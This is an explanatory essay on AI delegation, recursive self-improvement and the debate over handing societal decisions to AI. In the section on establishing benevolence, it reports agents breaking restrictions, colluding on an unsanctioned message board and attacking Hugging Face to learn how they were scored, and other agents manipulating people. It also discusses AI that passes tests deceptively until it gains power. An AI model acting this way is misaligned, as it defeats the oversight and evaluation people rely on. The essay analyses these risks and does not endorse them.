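# Human decision-making and mathematical skill when AI runs large parts of civilisation

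## Recursive self-improvement and what has already been delegated to AI

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems in wide use in 2026 are built on large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and can then write prose, computer code and mathematics. Many now work as agents. A person sets a task, and the agent plans the steps, runs other software and corrects its own errors until it finishes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, already use such agents for much of the work of building their next models.

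Suppose a health ministry also delegates work to AI systems, which study a new vaccine, draft the rules for its use, and run booking and delivery. What must officials, doctors and voters still be able to do?

Part of the answer depends on how much authority AI systems have received along with the work. *Delegation* means giving a task or a decision to an AI system while a person keeps the authority to take it back. A *handover* (some writers say handoff) gives AI systems lasting authority over decisions that shape society, so that people no longer have the final say. The amount of work given to AI does not determine which of the two has happened. A ministry that has AI write every draft has still only delegated the work, as long as someone there can reject a draft. That person needs the ability to judge drafts as well as the legal right to reject them, because an official who cannot tell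 a good draft from a bad one has little basis for using that right.

### Producing, checking and choosing

Discussions of whether people will "keep their skills" tend to merge three abilities. The first is producing an answer, such as designing a vaccine trial, writing rules or proving a theorem. The second is checking an answer that came from elsewhere. The third is choosing which questions to ask and which goals to serve, such as whether a ministry should try to prevent the most deaths or protect the youngest first.

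Some answers are easier to check than others. Anyone who can multiply can check that 8,051 is 83 times 97, though finding the two factors takes longer. A vaccine policy is much harder to check, because its effects take years to appear and a reviewer may have to redo most of the analysis to find a mistake. A choice of goals has no answer key, so a person cannot check it in the same sense.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published in June 2026, describes a similar ladder in an engineer's career. Newcomers get fully specified tasks, such as repairing an export button. More experienced engineers get a goal without a method, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. According to Anthropic, Claude could by then handle much of the work on the lower rungs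 but still had large gaps in its ability to choose goals. Engineers have so far reached senior roles by first doing the lower-level work that AI now does.

### From Good's argument to Anthropic's loop

The idea that machines might take over their own design is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design an even better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

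Good's argument gives grounds for thinking that machines can repeatedly improve themselves, but it does not show that the gains would add up to an explosion. That depends on how each gain compares with the one before, which the argument leaves open. Suppose the first redesign improves the machine by an amount g, and each later redesign yields r times the gain of the one before. The total gain is then g(1 + r + r² + …). If r is below 1, because good ideas get harder to find, the total never exceeds g/(1 − r). At r = 0.5, all the redesigns together achieve only twice as much as the first. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

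In *recursive self-improvement*, as the process is now called, AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same, with little human input. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic wrote that AI had not reached this point and that it was not inevitable. The essay examines the parts of the work of building AI that systems already do, whereas Good started from a machine better than humans at everything.

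Anthropic's engineers wrote their own code until 2023. Then they began copying short snippets from chatbots, and later agents began to edit whole files. By mid-2026, agents ran code on their own and passed hours of work to other agents.

AI models also do some of the experimental work in AI research. Anthropic asks each new model to make a small AI training program run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In a more open-ended project, agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about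 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads each proposed code change before it is merged. When the company ran the tool on past code changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind previous incidents on the company's website. People also review the code, and their review has become the bottleneck.

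The evidence is thinnest for the last part, research direction. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whose step was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. But choosing moments when the researcher had gone wrong favoured the models. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore real evidence of improvement between models, but weak evidence that Claude chooses better than a good researcher.

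If agents came to do all four parts well, each version of Claude could build the next. Until then, the parts that people do limit the pace, as described by a rule in computer science called Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. For example, if AI does 90% of research work ten times faster than people did, the whole becomes about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did that 90% instantly, the whole would become only ten times faster, because people would still do the other 10% at the old speed. A company in a race therefore has a growing reason to take people out of the checking and the choosing, since those steps take up an increasing share of the time as AI speeds up the rest.

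### The three scenarios of June 2026

Anthropic sketched three futures, and in one of them the trend stalls. Exponential growth may level off into an S-curve, more data and computing may not produce research judgement, or chips and electricity may run short. Today's systems would still spread through the economy, and a company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000. Favaro and Clark thought this future unlikely because no capability they could measure had yet stopped improving.

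In another scenario, which the essay described as the most likely, efficiency gains compound. AI does most of AI development while people still set research directions and judge results, and organisations of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

The remaining scenario is full recursive self-improvement, in which only computing power and the efficiency of algorithms determine how fast AI improves. People would shift most of their effort to overseeing and verifying a "virtual lab" run by AI systems. Favaro and Clark were least certain about how this scenario would go. Well-behaved models might solve safety problems that people could not, or small faults might compound from one generation of models to the next until people lost control.

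A natural objection is that a system without research taste will never drive progress by itself, because choosing the problems is the part that matters. The essay replies that breakthroughs arrive years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never acquired taste, each researcher would steer far more work than before. This is a good case for the middle scenario, but it does not show that the loop will close, and the essay concedes that nobody knows whether present training methods can supply the missing judgement.

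Anthropic, which wrote the essay, is an interested party. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the essay, which calls for a way to pause AI development, appeared as the company was preparing to go public. The scenarios are still relevant to human skills, even for readers who don't trust the company's forecast, because in all of them people produce less and somebody still has to verify what AI produces.

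### How far delegation has gone

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In an October 2026 securities filing, the company put the share for September above 90%. These percentages don't measure who decided what to build, how hard the code was to write, or how carefully anyone read it. They also don't measure productivity. Engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. When it polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, and the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

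*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's attempt to measure recursive self-improvement more directly. Anthropic's figure of 26% is for August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" here includes human supervision, so the figure measures how much work is delegated to Claude, not whether humans have handed over control. It also depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models and doesn't measure Claude's share of the important decisions.

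According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. This ratio compares running time, and an agent may get more or less done in an hour than a person does. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of research, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. People stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI says that people still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to deploy a system. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

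**Time horizons.** The best-known outside measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that the model has an even chance of completing. To estimate it, METR pays professionals to do the tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and fits a curve for the model's chance of success against human time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They found that the horizon doubled about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year.

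A 27-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it would take a person, not how long a model can work unattended. Agents usually finish faster than people do. The person is assumed to be a newcomer without background knowledge of the project, so an experienced employee would often need less time. Most of METR's tasks come from software, machine learning and computer security, and a program can score them, but METR has found that models do worse on messier work.

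Even odds of success at a given task length are an average, and the odds on individual tasks can be very different. OpenAI's older model GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about an hour and a half to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Someone who delegates a batch of such tasks has to find out which ones failed, and that again takes skill at checking.

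Estimates for long tasks are also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that one model's horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and finds that those between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. On that finding, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

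The horizons look shorter inside companies. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's November finding that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. The agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such company data with METR-style horizons that forecasters derive from a general index of AI ability. At an 80% success rate, the derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

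Naam takes this as a refutation of the forecasts, but the two sets of numbers may be better read as measuring different things, one performance on self-contained tasks with clear scoring and the other performance on ordinary work. For a ministry deciding what it can safely delegate, the shorter horizons are the more useful guide. METR's own November results on tasks that involve choosing and checking without an answer key support this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

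### From AI research to the economy and the state

The usual account of how this might lead to AI running large parts of a society is a chain of steps, some of which are much easier to observe than others.

Observations show, with the limits just given, that AI systems do most of the coding and a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. The claim that this makes AI itself improve faster rests partly on observation. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises what they found. METR estimated that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a broad index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when the data included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps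 80% of the acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

Outsiders cannot fully check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to a notice at the start of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A second sign comes from OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined the company's figures on how badly its models predict unseen text from its own code. The error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. This trend cannot separate the work of AI agents from other causes, such as more computing power.

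It is still a forecast that AI systems will close the loop by also setting the direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues from the METR report that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That requires gains to continue in the skill that is measured least well. In terms of the series above, we would expect a doubled pace if r were high, but one year of data cannot show that r will stay high.

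Next, the ability to do AI research would have to carry over to other fields. Anthropic expects that it would, and that such systems could then begin to transform the other sciences. Mathematics is an observed case, since AI systems solved long-open problems there in 2026, but a machine can check the answers in mathematics. For sciences that depend on slow experiments, this transfer of ability is still a forecast.

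Delegation to AI has begun to spread into the wider economy, most clearly in software. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, recorded about one billion code submissions in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. In Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in important software within weeks, faster than people could repair them. When AI produces work faster than staff can handle it, an organisation can hire more people, leave the work undone or let AI do the next step too. Competition favours the last option. One forecast is that firms will go on to run with a tenth or a hundredth of their present staff.

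The same pressures could eventually lead a government agency to delegate its analysis, then its drafting, then its routine decisions, and finally to stop overruling the system. Only that last step would be a handover, and none of the figures on code, research or time horizons measures it. Favaro and Clark also list things that more intelligence does not speed up, such as learning what a drug does over decades of use or reaching the date when the constitution allows an election. These delays give people some time to decide which authority to keep.

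People disagree about where this chain should end and whether anyone will choose where it does. Some think humanity should hand over control to AI, or inevitably will, a position critics call *handoverism*. Others want humans to keep making decisions, however capable AI becomes, and to keep practising the skills this requires. A more pessimistic view is that humans will lose control as AI replaces people in many small steps, without any single seizure of power, a process known as *gradual disempowerment*. Still others expect human skills to change rather than disappear, as they did with earlier tools.

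## The case for handing decisions to AI, and the utopias behind it

In October 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published the best-known defence of a handover, *Against Against Handover*. The essay separates two ideas that critics often confuse, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*. Successionism holds that AI should replace humans as the rulers of Earth, even if human interests suffer. Almost everyone who works on AI safety rejects it. Handoverism, which Alexander finds plausible, puts human interests first and holds that aligned AI systems, whose goals match those of the people they work for, may serve those interests best from positions of control.

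The distinction matters because some writers do defend successionism. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) cites Ginevra Davis's essay *The Silicon Man*, which proposes that humanity may fulfil its purpose by creating its own successors. Alexander, by contrast, relies only on what people already want from a government.

### The state as a service provider

Alexander treats the state as a provider of services. People want safe streets, fair courts and protection from epidemics, and they put up with ministers and officials because somebody has to provide them. If machines could provide these services better, people would have reason to switch, just as a patient has reason to leave a bad doctor for a good one.

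This explains why someone might want AI to do more of the state's work, but a handover also takes away the human veto. The argument for removing it is that vetoes can make decisions worse. Suppose the health ministry's AI and its chief medical officer disagree about 100 vaccine licences, and the AI is right about 80 of them. If the officer overrules it every time, the ministry gets 20 right instead of 80. Overruling it only in selected cases improves the results only if the officer is right in more than half of those cases. The officer should therefore keep the veto if they can recognise the AI's mistakes, but will otherwise do harm by using it.

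The case for a handover therefore gets stronger as people get worse at checking AI decisions. If a ministry lets its staff lose the ability to judge vaccine trials, their vetoes will eventually do more harm than good. That would be a good reason to remove the veto, but it would not show that the ministry was right to let them lose the skill.

Democracies already keep some decisions away from voters and politicians. In many countries an independent central bank sets interest rates, because politicians are tempted to cut them before an election. This supports part of Alexander's case, since it shows that people can accept rule by experts when the results are better. But the bank's power is delegated, and a parliament can still rewrite its mandate or replace its governors.

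The comparison with a doctor has a similar limit. Patients benefit from choosing their doctor partly because they can leave. If a handover is permanent, people can switch providers only once, and after that no competition keeps the new provider honest. A defender can reply that an aligned AI would step down if people would be better off without it. But people would then depend entirely on the AI's goals for protection, because they could no longer choose to leave.

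### Five versions of handover

Alexander describes five forms a handover could take. Parekh places them on a scale that starts from today's human government. Most of their names refer to political ideas older than AI, and those ideas suggest which powers each form would leave to people.

The first is *Kemalist AI*. Kemal Atatürk founded the Turkish republic, and after his death the Turkish army regarded itself as the guardian of his secular constitution. It overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 and allowed elections again within a few years each time. An AI like this would leave ordinary government to elected politicians and step in only when they broke certain basic rules. People would keep most decisions and get the rest back after each intervention. They could not easily remove the AI, because it might treat a vote to do so as a breach of those rules. Atatürk's own rule suggests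 another version, in which a strong ruler modernises a country and competitive elections come later. People would then give up much more at the start and have to trust the AI to step down.

*President Claude* puts an AI model in the office of president. A president shares power with a legislature and courts, and loses the job if voters prefer someone else. If Claude held the post on those terms, people could take back its powers at the next election or by impeachment, so legally this would be closer to delegation than to a handover. It would become a handover if the office lost its time limit, or if no human candidate could do the job any longer.

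A *Parliament of Angels* would replace the single ruler with an assembly of AI systems. The name recalls James Madison's remark in the *Federalist Papers* (1788) that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. An assembly can outvote a mistaken member, but only if the members make different mistakes. If each of 11 members is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98.8% of the time. If the members are copies of one model and all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time. People could take power back if they elected the members or could recall them, but not if the assembly appointed its own successors.

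The *Night Watchman* is named after the night-watchman state, which political philosophers define as one that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. An AI in this role might prevent wars and engineered plagues but leave taxes, schools and vaccines to people, so it would decide far fewer questions than President Claude. Its later place on the scale makes sense if its authority is permanent. It probably has to be, because the AI could not stop a government from starting a war if that government could dismiss it.

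In the last version, *God*, people reserve no powers. Teslo, who thinks Alexander favours this version, quotes his condition that people first determine "to our own satisfaction" that the godlike AI is fully aligned. Alexander would then let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. In a hostile reply, *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) singles out the instruction Alexander would give the AI to arrange the universe as it sees fit. People could still ask for their powers back, but the AI would decide whether to return them.

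The service-provider argument supports President Claude better than it supports God, since voters can dismiss a president who serves them badly. To extend the argument to God, a defender must also claim that the power to dismiss a sufficiently good AI is worthless. Whether people could actually dismiss a very capable system is a separate, practical question.

Much less has been written about how a society would get from its present institutions to any of these. Teslo had trouble finding a concrete account of how a handover would work in practice, and names *AI 2040*, a proposal by several of the most prominent members of the AI safety community, as the most concrete. Any such proposal has to specify who may authorise the handover and what evidence they need first. Teslo also asks what part the consent of most of humanity would play.

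Parekh doubts that a single AI will receive the power. He expects billions of AI systems working for eight billion people. If he is right, God and President Claude describe an unlikely world, and people would hand small amounts of authority to many different systems.

### Good forecasts and good goals

The service-provider argument also assumes that AI would decide better than officials. Some of the best evidence for this comes from forecasting, where predictions can eventually be checked against what happened. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

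Metaculus, the website behind the contest, also compares teams of professionals with teams of bots. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) covers questions from May to August 2026. Ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. Metaculus scores are logarithmic, so a lead of 20 points is like giving 61% to what happened when the other side gave it 50%, and a lead of 0.26 points is like giving it 50.1%.

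A health minister would be foolish to ignore a forecaster this good, but its forecasts don't settle what the ministry should aim for. Suppose the AI predicts, correctly, that one vaccine plan will prevent 1,000 deaths among people with about 8 years left to live, and that another will prevent 700 deaths among people with about 60 years left. The first plan saves more lives, but the second saves more years of life, about 42,000 against 8,000. Even with perfect forecasts, the minister still has to choose between them, with no correct answer to check the choice against.

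Tournament forecasters mostly predict what will happen, usually within months, while a minister needs to know what would happen under each of several plans, often over decades. The ministry will carry out only one plan, so nobody can score the forecasts for the others.

People could use good forecasts without handing over decisions by setting the goals themselves and leaving the predictions to AI. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar system called futarchy, in which voters and their representatives define a measure of national welfare and betting markets predict which policies would raise it. AI forecasters could replace the markets. This would be delegation rather than a handover as long as people could redefine the measure. They would still need the skill to notice when a policy raises the measure but makes life worse.

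Defenders of a handover can answer that choosing goals is also partly prediction. An AI could forecast what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think, and then act on that. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It would help when goals rest on factual mistakes, as when someone opposes a vaccine because they wrongly believe it causes infertility. It works less well when people would still disagree after learning all the facts. Someone must then decide whose considered wishes count and how to combine them, which is again a choice of goals. METR found in November that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is another reason not to infer good judgement about goals from good forecasts.

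### Four imagined futures

People who find a handover attractive often picture the society that would follow, and several of these pictures come from fiction. A story can show what a future would require, though not that it is likely. In each of the four works below, the author assumes something that a real handover would have to achieve.

Isaac Asimov's story *The Evitable Conflict* (1950) takes place in 2052, when four giant computers called the Machines plan the world's economy and human officials carry out the plans. The head of the world government, Stephen Byerley, notices small faults, such as a surplus of steel and a delay on a canal in Mexico. He suspects that members of an anti-Machine movement are disobeying instructions. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, works out that the Machines had allowed for the disobedience and caused the faults deliberately, to move their opponents out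 of influential posts with as little harm as possible.

The Machines make the decisions, and people are left with administration. Nobody can check the plans, because engineers developed each Machine over about ten rounds, each time using one artificial brain to calculate the design of a more complex one. The arrangement depends on a rule against harming humans, which has to survive all ten rounds and extend from individuals to humanity as a whole. When Byerley objects that mankind has lost its say in its own future, Calvin answers that it never had one, because economic forces and wars had always determined its future. This is a serious argument for a handover, because it lowers the standard the Machines have to meet, but it treats weak control as no control. Governments before the Machines could at least find out that a policy had failed and try another, while Byerley needed an expert to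 tell him that there was a policy at all.

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, present the most attractive version of this utopia. The Culture is a civilisation of trillions of people without money or poverty. Enormously capable AIs called Minds run its ships and artificial worlds. In *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), Banks explained that citizens can call a referendum on any issue and each has one vote. In practice, the Minds handle nearly everything, including much of foreign policy. In *The Player of Games* (1988), they steer the hero, Gurgeh, into a mission whose purpose he learns only at the end.

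Citizens of the Culture keep many skills, but rarely because anyone needs them. Gurgeh is a master of board games. In *Look to Windward* (2000), a composer asks a Mind whether it could write a symphony as good as his, and is distressed to learn that it could. The Mind replies that people climb mountains even when others can fly to the top. That is a good argument for music, and for mathematics done as an art, but a poor one for the skill of checking a government, because checking for pleasure doesn't protect anyone if people can't act on what they find.

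Banks's utopia depends on Minds that like people and want them to flourish, and on abundance that leaves little to fight over. He also added a political safeguard. A group that dislikes a decision can fly away through space and support itself, as the Peace Faction does when the rest of the Culture goes to war. People who share one planet and one electricity grid would find it much harder to leave.

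In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would be left for people to do in a "solved world", where technology has matured and society is well governed. He distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. In shallow redundancy, machines take over paid work and people turn to leisure. In deep redundancy, much of leisure also loses its practical point, because nobody needs to exercise if a drug produces the same fitness, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge into the brain.

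Bostrom argues that life could still go well, through pleasure, rich experience and activities that people value for their own sake. People could also set themselves artificial goals. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so a machine that drops it in does not help. Other purposes would come from social ties, such as a family tradition that a particular person cooks the meal. In the book, Bostrom mostly leaves open who governs, because he assumes good government already exists. He therefore answers the worry that life after a handover would be empty, but gives no reason to expect the handover to go well.

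*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes what could go right with AI within about a decade. Amodei imagines millions of copies of a very capable AI, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", compressing 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Humans still run governments. He wants a coalition of democracies to get the most powerful AI first and use its lead to protect itself and bring other countries in. The result depends on the coalition keeping that lead, and on a shortage of intelligence being the main limit on progress in biology.

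Amodei expects people to stay useful at work for a time, because they can specialise in whatever AI does relatively less well. In the longer run, he thinks the present economic system will no longer make sense. One replacement he considers is an economy of AI systems that give people resources for whatever the systems judge worth rewarding, on a basis derived from human values. Zhou reads the essay as a picture of replacement by loving, paternalistic intelligences. That reading fits this passage, because a body that decides what human behaviour to reward holds a great deal of power even without public office. It is too strong for the essay as a whole, which insists on democratic government. Amodei also argues that a task doesn't become pointless because an AI could do it better, since most people have never been the best in the world at anything.

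### Who holds the view

The Culture also comes up in the argument over what people at AI companies believe. According to Parekh, Amodei once called it the closest picture of a good future, and Elon Musk has called the novels the best picture of a future with AI. Liking the novels does not commit anyone to a policy, so critics have looked for better evidence.

Teslo, a scientist and writer, had moved to San Francisco three weeks before she published her essay. She estimated that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the AI companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. Her estimate is an impression from conversations, not a survey result, so it is better evidence that the view is common in these circles than of how common it is. It includes both people who want a handover and people who only expect one. An employee of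 a large AI company told her that he did not prefer rule by an AI, but saw no other option after superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which he thought nobody could now stop.

On 25 November 2026 the news site Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that leading AI executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender "some decision-making power" to superintelligent systems. Critics said this could lead to a loss of free will. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the report's framing uncharitable, since anyone who lets an AI agent write code already lets it make some decisions. The quoted phrase covers both delegation and handover, and only a handover would justify the critics' alarm.

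Amodei rejected the description the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling it "absurd". Amodei wrote that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. A Chinese report on the same post, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥让AI接管人类意志说法荒谬，并讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), relays his claim that this argument against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. This is a direct answer to the service-provider argument, because an efficient autocrat might also run good hospitals, and most people don't think that settles who should rule.

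Amodei distinguished governing a society from automating particular tasks, such as driving, designing cancer drugs or writing a whole program. He accepted a lot of automation of such tasks, but suggested that recursive self-improvement may need limits. Earlier in November his company had said it would be unsafe to let Claude build the next frontier model on its own without real human oversight and understanding. He also thought people may want to do some things themselves even where AI does them better, to keep their understanding of important matters, according to 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026). On this point he agrees with the critics of handoverism, who want people to stay in practice.

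Amodei's rivals had been saying similar things about human control. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke of keeping human agency over the future, and Alexandr Wang of Meta said people should not accept handing society over to AI. Amodei replied that these companies sell products that automate tasks just as much as Anthropic's do. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject.

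Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) describes an old Anthropic slide, made public through litigation, that gave the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Parekh reports that Tom Brown, a co-founder of the company, spoke of an expected "handoff" in a 2025 interview. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that readers can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. He adds that the view is mainstream among effective altruists, a movement with a lot of influence at the company.

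Mowshowitz looked for contradictions and concluded that the denial matches Amodei's other public statements. The closest he found to an exception was a 2023 slide, which he doubts the company had fully approved. His conclusion seems right about Amodei's stated position. Statements by Amodei's colleagues are evidence of opinion inside Anthropic, but weaker evidence of what its chief executive wants. Amodei's passage on AI systems that reward people gives Williams some support, but Amodei offered it as one possibility among several.

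Lovely makes a different complaint, which doesn't depend on what Amodei privately believes. He argues that nobody voted for machines that replace people, so a company racing to build them is not acting democratically, whatever it says about elections. A company could oppose a handover in principle and still create the conditions for one. Mowshowitz quotes a related point from an OpenAI employee who posts as roon. Roon wrote that opposing a handover in principle is easy, but that for decades the organisations that gave more of themselves to the development of AI have been the ones that succeeded.

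### Could anyone establish an AI's benevolence beforehand?

Alexander's last version starts only after people are satisfied that the AI is fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could determine that. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, think nobody can with present methods. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that a superintelligent AI would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected result of building one with today's understanding is human extinction.

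It is hard to tell whether an AI system is benevolent, partly because tests show behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a system is benevolent, and that a benevolent system would certainly pass their test. If a system with bad goals would pass 10% of the time, a pass raises their confidence to about 91%. But a very capable system with bad goals might recognise the test and behave well until it had power. If such a system would pass 90% of the time, a pass raises their confidence only to about 53%. These tests therefore become less informative as systems get better at recognising them, unless testers improve as fast.

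More testing gives only limited evidence of how an AI system would behave after a permanent handover. If a system passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, a standard statistical rule allows 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 similar cases. Cases after the handover would differ because people could no longer switch the system off, as they could in every trial. No trial can reproduce that condition exactly, since giving the system permanent power would itself be a permanent handover.

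Events in 2026 tested how well developers can predict their own systems. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that agents began to break out of their restrictions inside OpenAI in May and attacked other companies' systems in July. In an incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people. When METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to attack mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

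That motive matters because a test of benevolence is also an evaluation, and these agents put great effort into finding out how their own evaluation worked. The incidents show that a leading company failed to foresee how its own agents would behave, even though those agents were much less capable than a godlike AI would be. They don't prove that a benevolent AI is impossible. A defender could point out that investigators reconstructed what had happened and that each failure of this sort teaches developers something, but that helps only while failures leave people able to learn from them.

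Defenders can answer that Alexander proposes handing over power only if people have established that the AI is aligned, so evidence that they can't yet do so is a reason to wait and doesn't refute him. This is correct, but the condition makes his argument much less useful as a guide to action, because nobody knows whether people will ever meet it. Meeting it would also take great skill, because people would have to judge the goals of a system far more capable than they are, in what would be their last binding decision.

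Another answer is that voters can't establish a president's benevolence beforehand either, and many leaders have seemed harmless until they had power. But societies limit terms and divide powers so that a mistake about a leader's character is not permanent, and the comparison supports handovers that keep such limits. A cautious defender could start with these limits and widen an AI's authority as its record grows, though a record built under supervision wouldn't show what the system would do unsupervised.

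Defenders of a handover also argue that the alternatives are worse. The employee who spoke to Teslo held this view, and Mowshowitz comes close to it, though he doesn't want a handover. He thinks every alternative he knows of is at least as bad or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence at all. Boaz Barak proposes that people keep control with the help of aligned AI systems that monitor the others. Mowshowitz says even that would need a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

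The case for a handover depends on how the chance that the AI is benevolent, p, compares with the chance that human control lasts, s. Suppose a successful handover is worth 1, a future under lasting human control is worth h, and a disastrous handover or an accidental loss of control is worth 0. A handover is then the better bet when p is greater than s × h. For someone who puts h at 0.8 and s at 90%, p has to exceed 72%. With the same h but s at only 30%, p has to exceed 24%.

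So a person can favour a handover on rather weak evidence that the AI is benevolent if they are pessimistic enough about human control. Slowing or stopping superintelligence development would raise s, and so would keeping people skilled enough to use the control they have. Disagreement about h is of a different kind. Someone who thinks self-government is worth having even when its results are worse may put h above 1, and if human control is also likely to last, no evidence of the AI's benevolence would be enough.

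## The case for humans continuing to decide, and the dystopias behind it

Many opponents of a handover to AI accept that it may one day choose vaccines, budgets and judges better than any minister can, but they still want people to keep the final say. Better AI would not change their minds, as it might for someone who only distrusts today's AI, so they have to explain why anyone should accept worse decisions.

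### Teslo's case against a comfortable future

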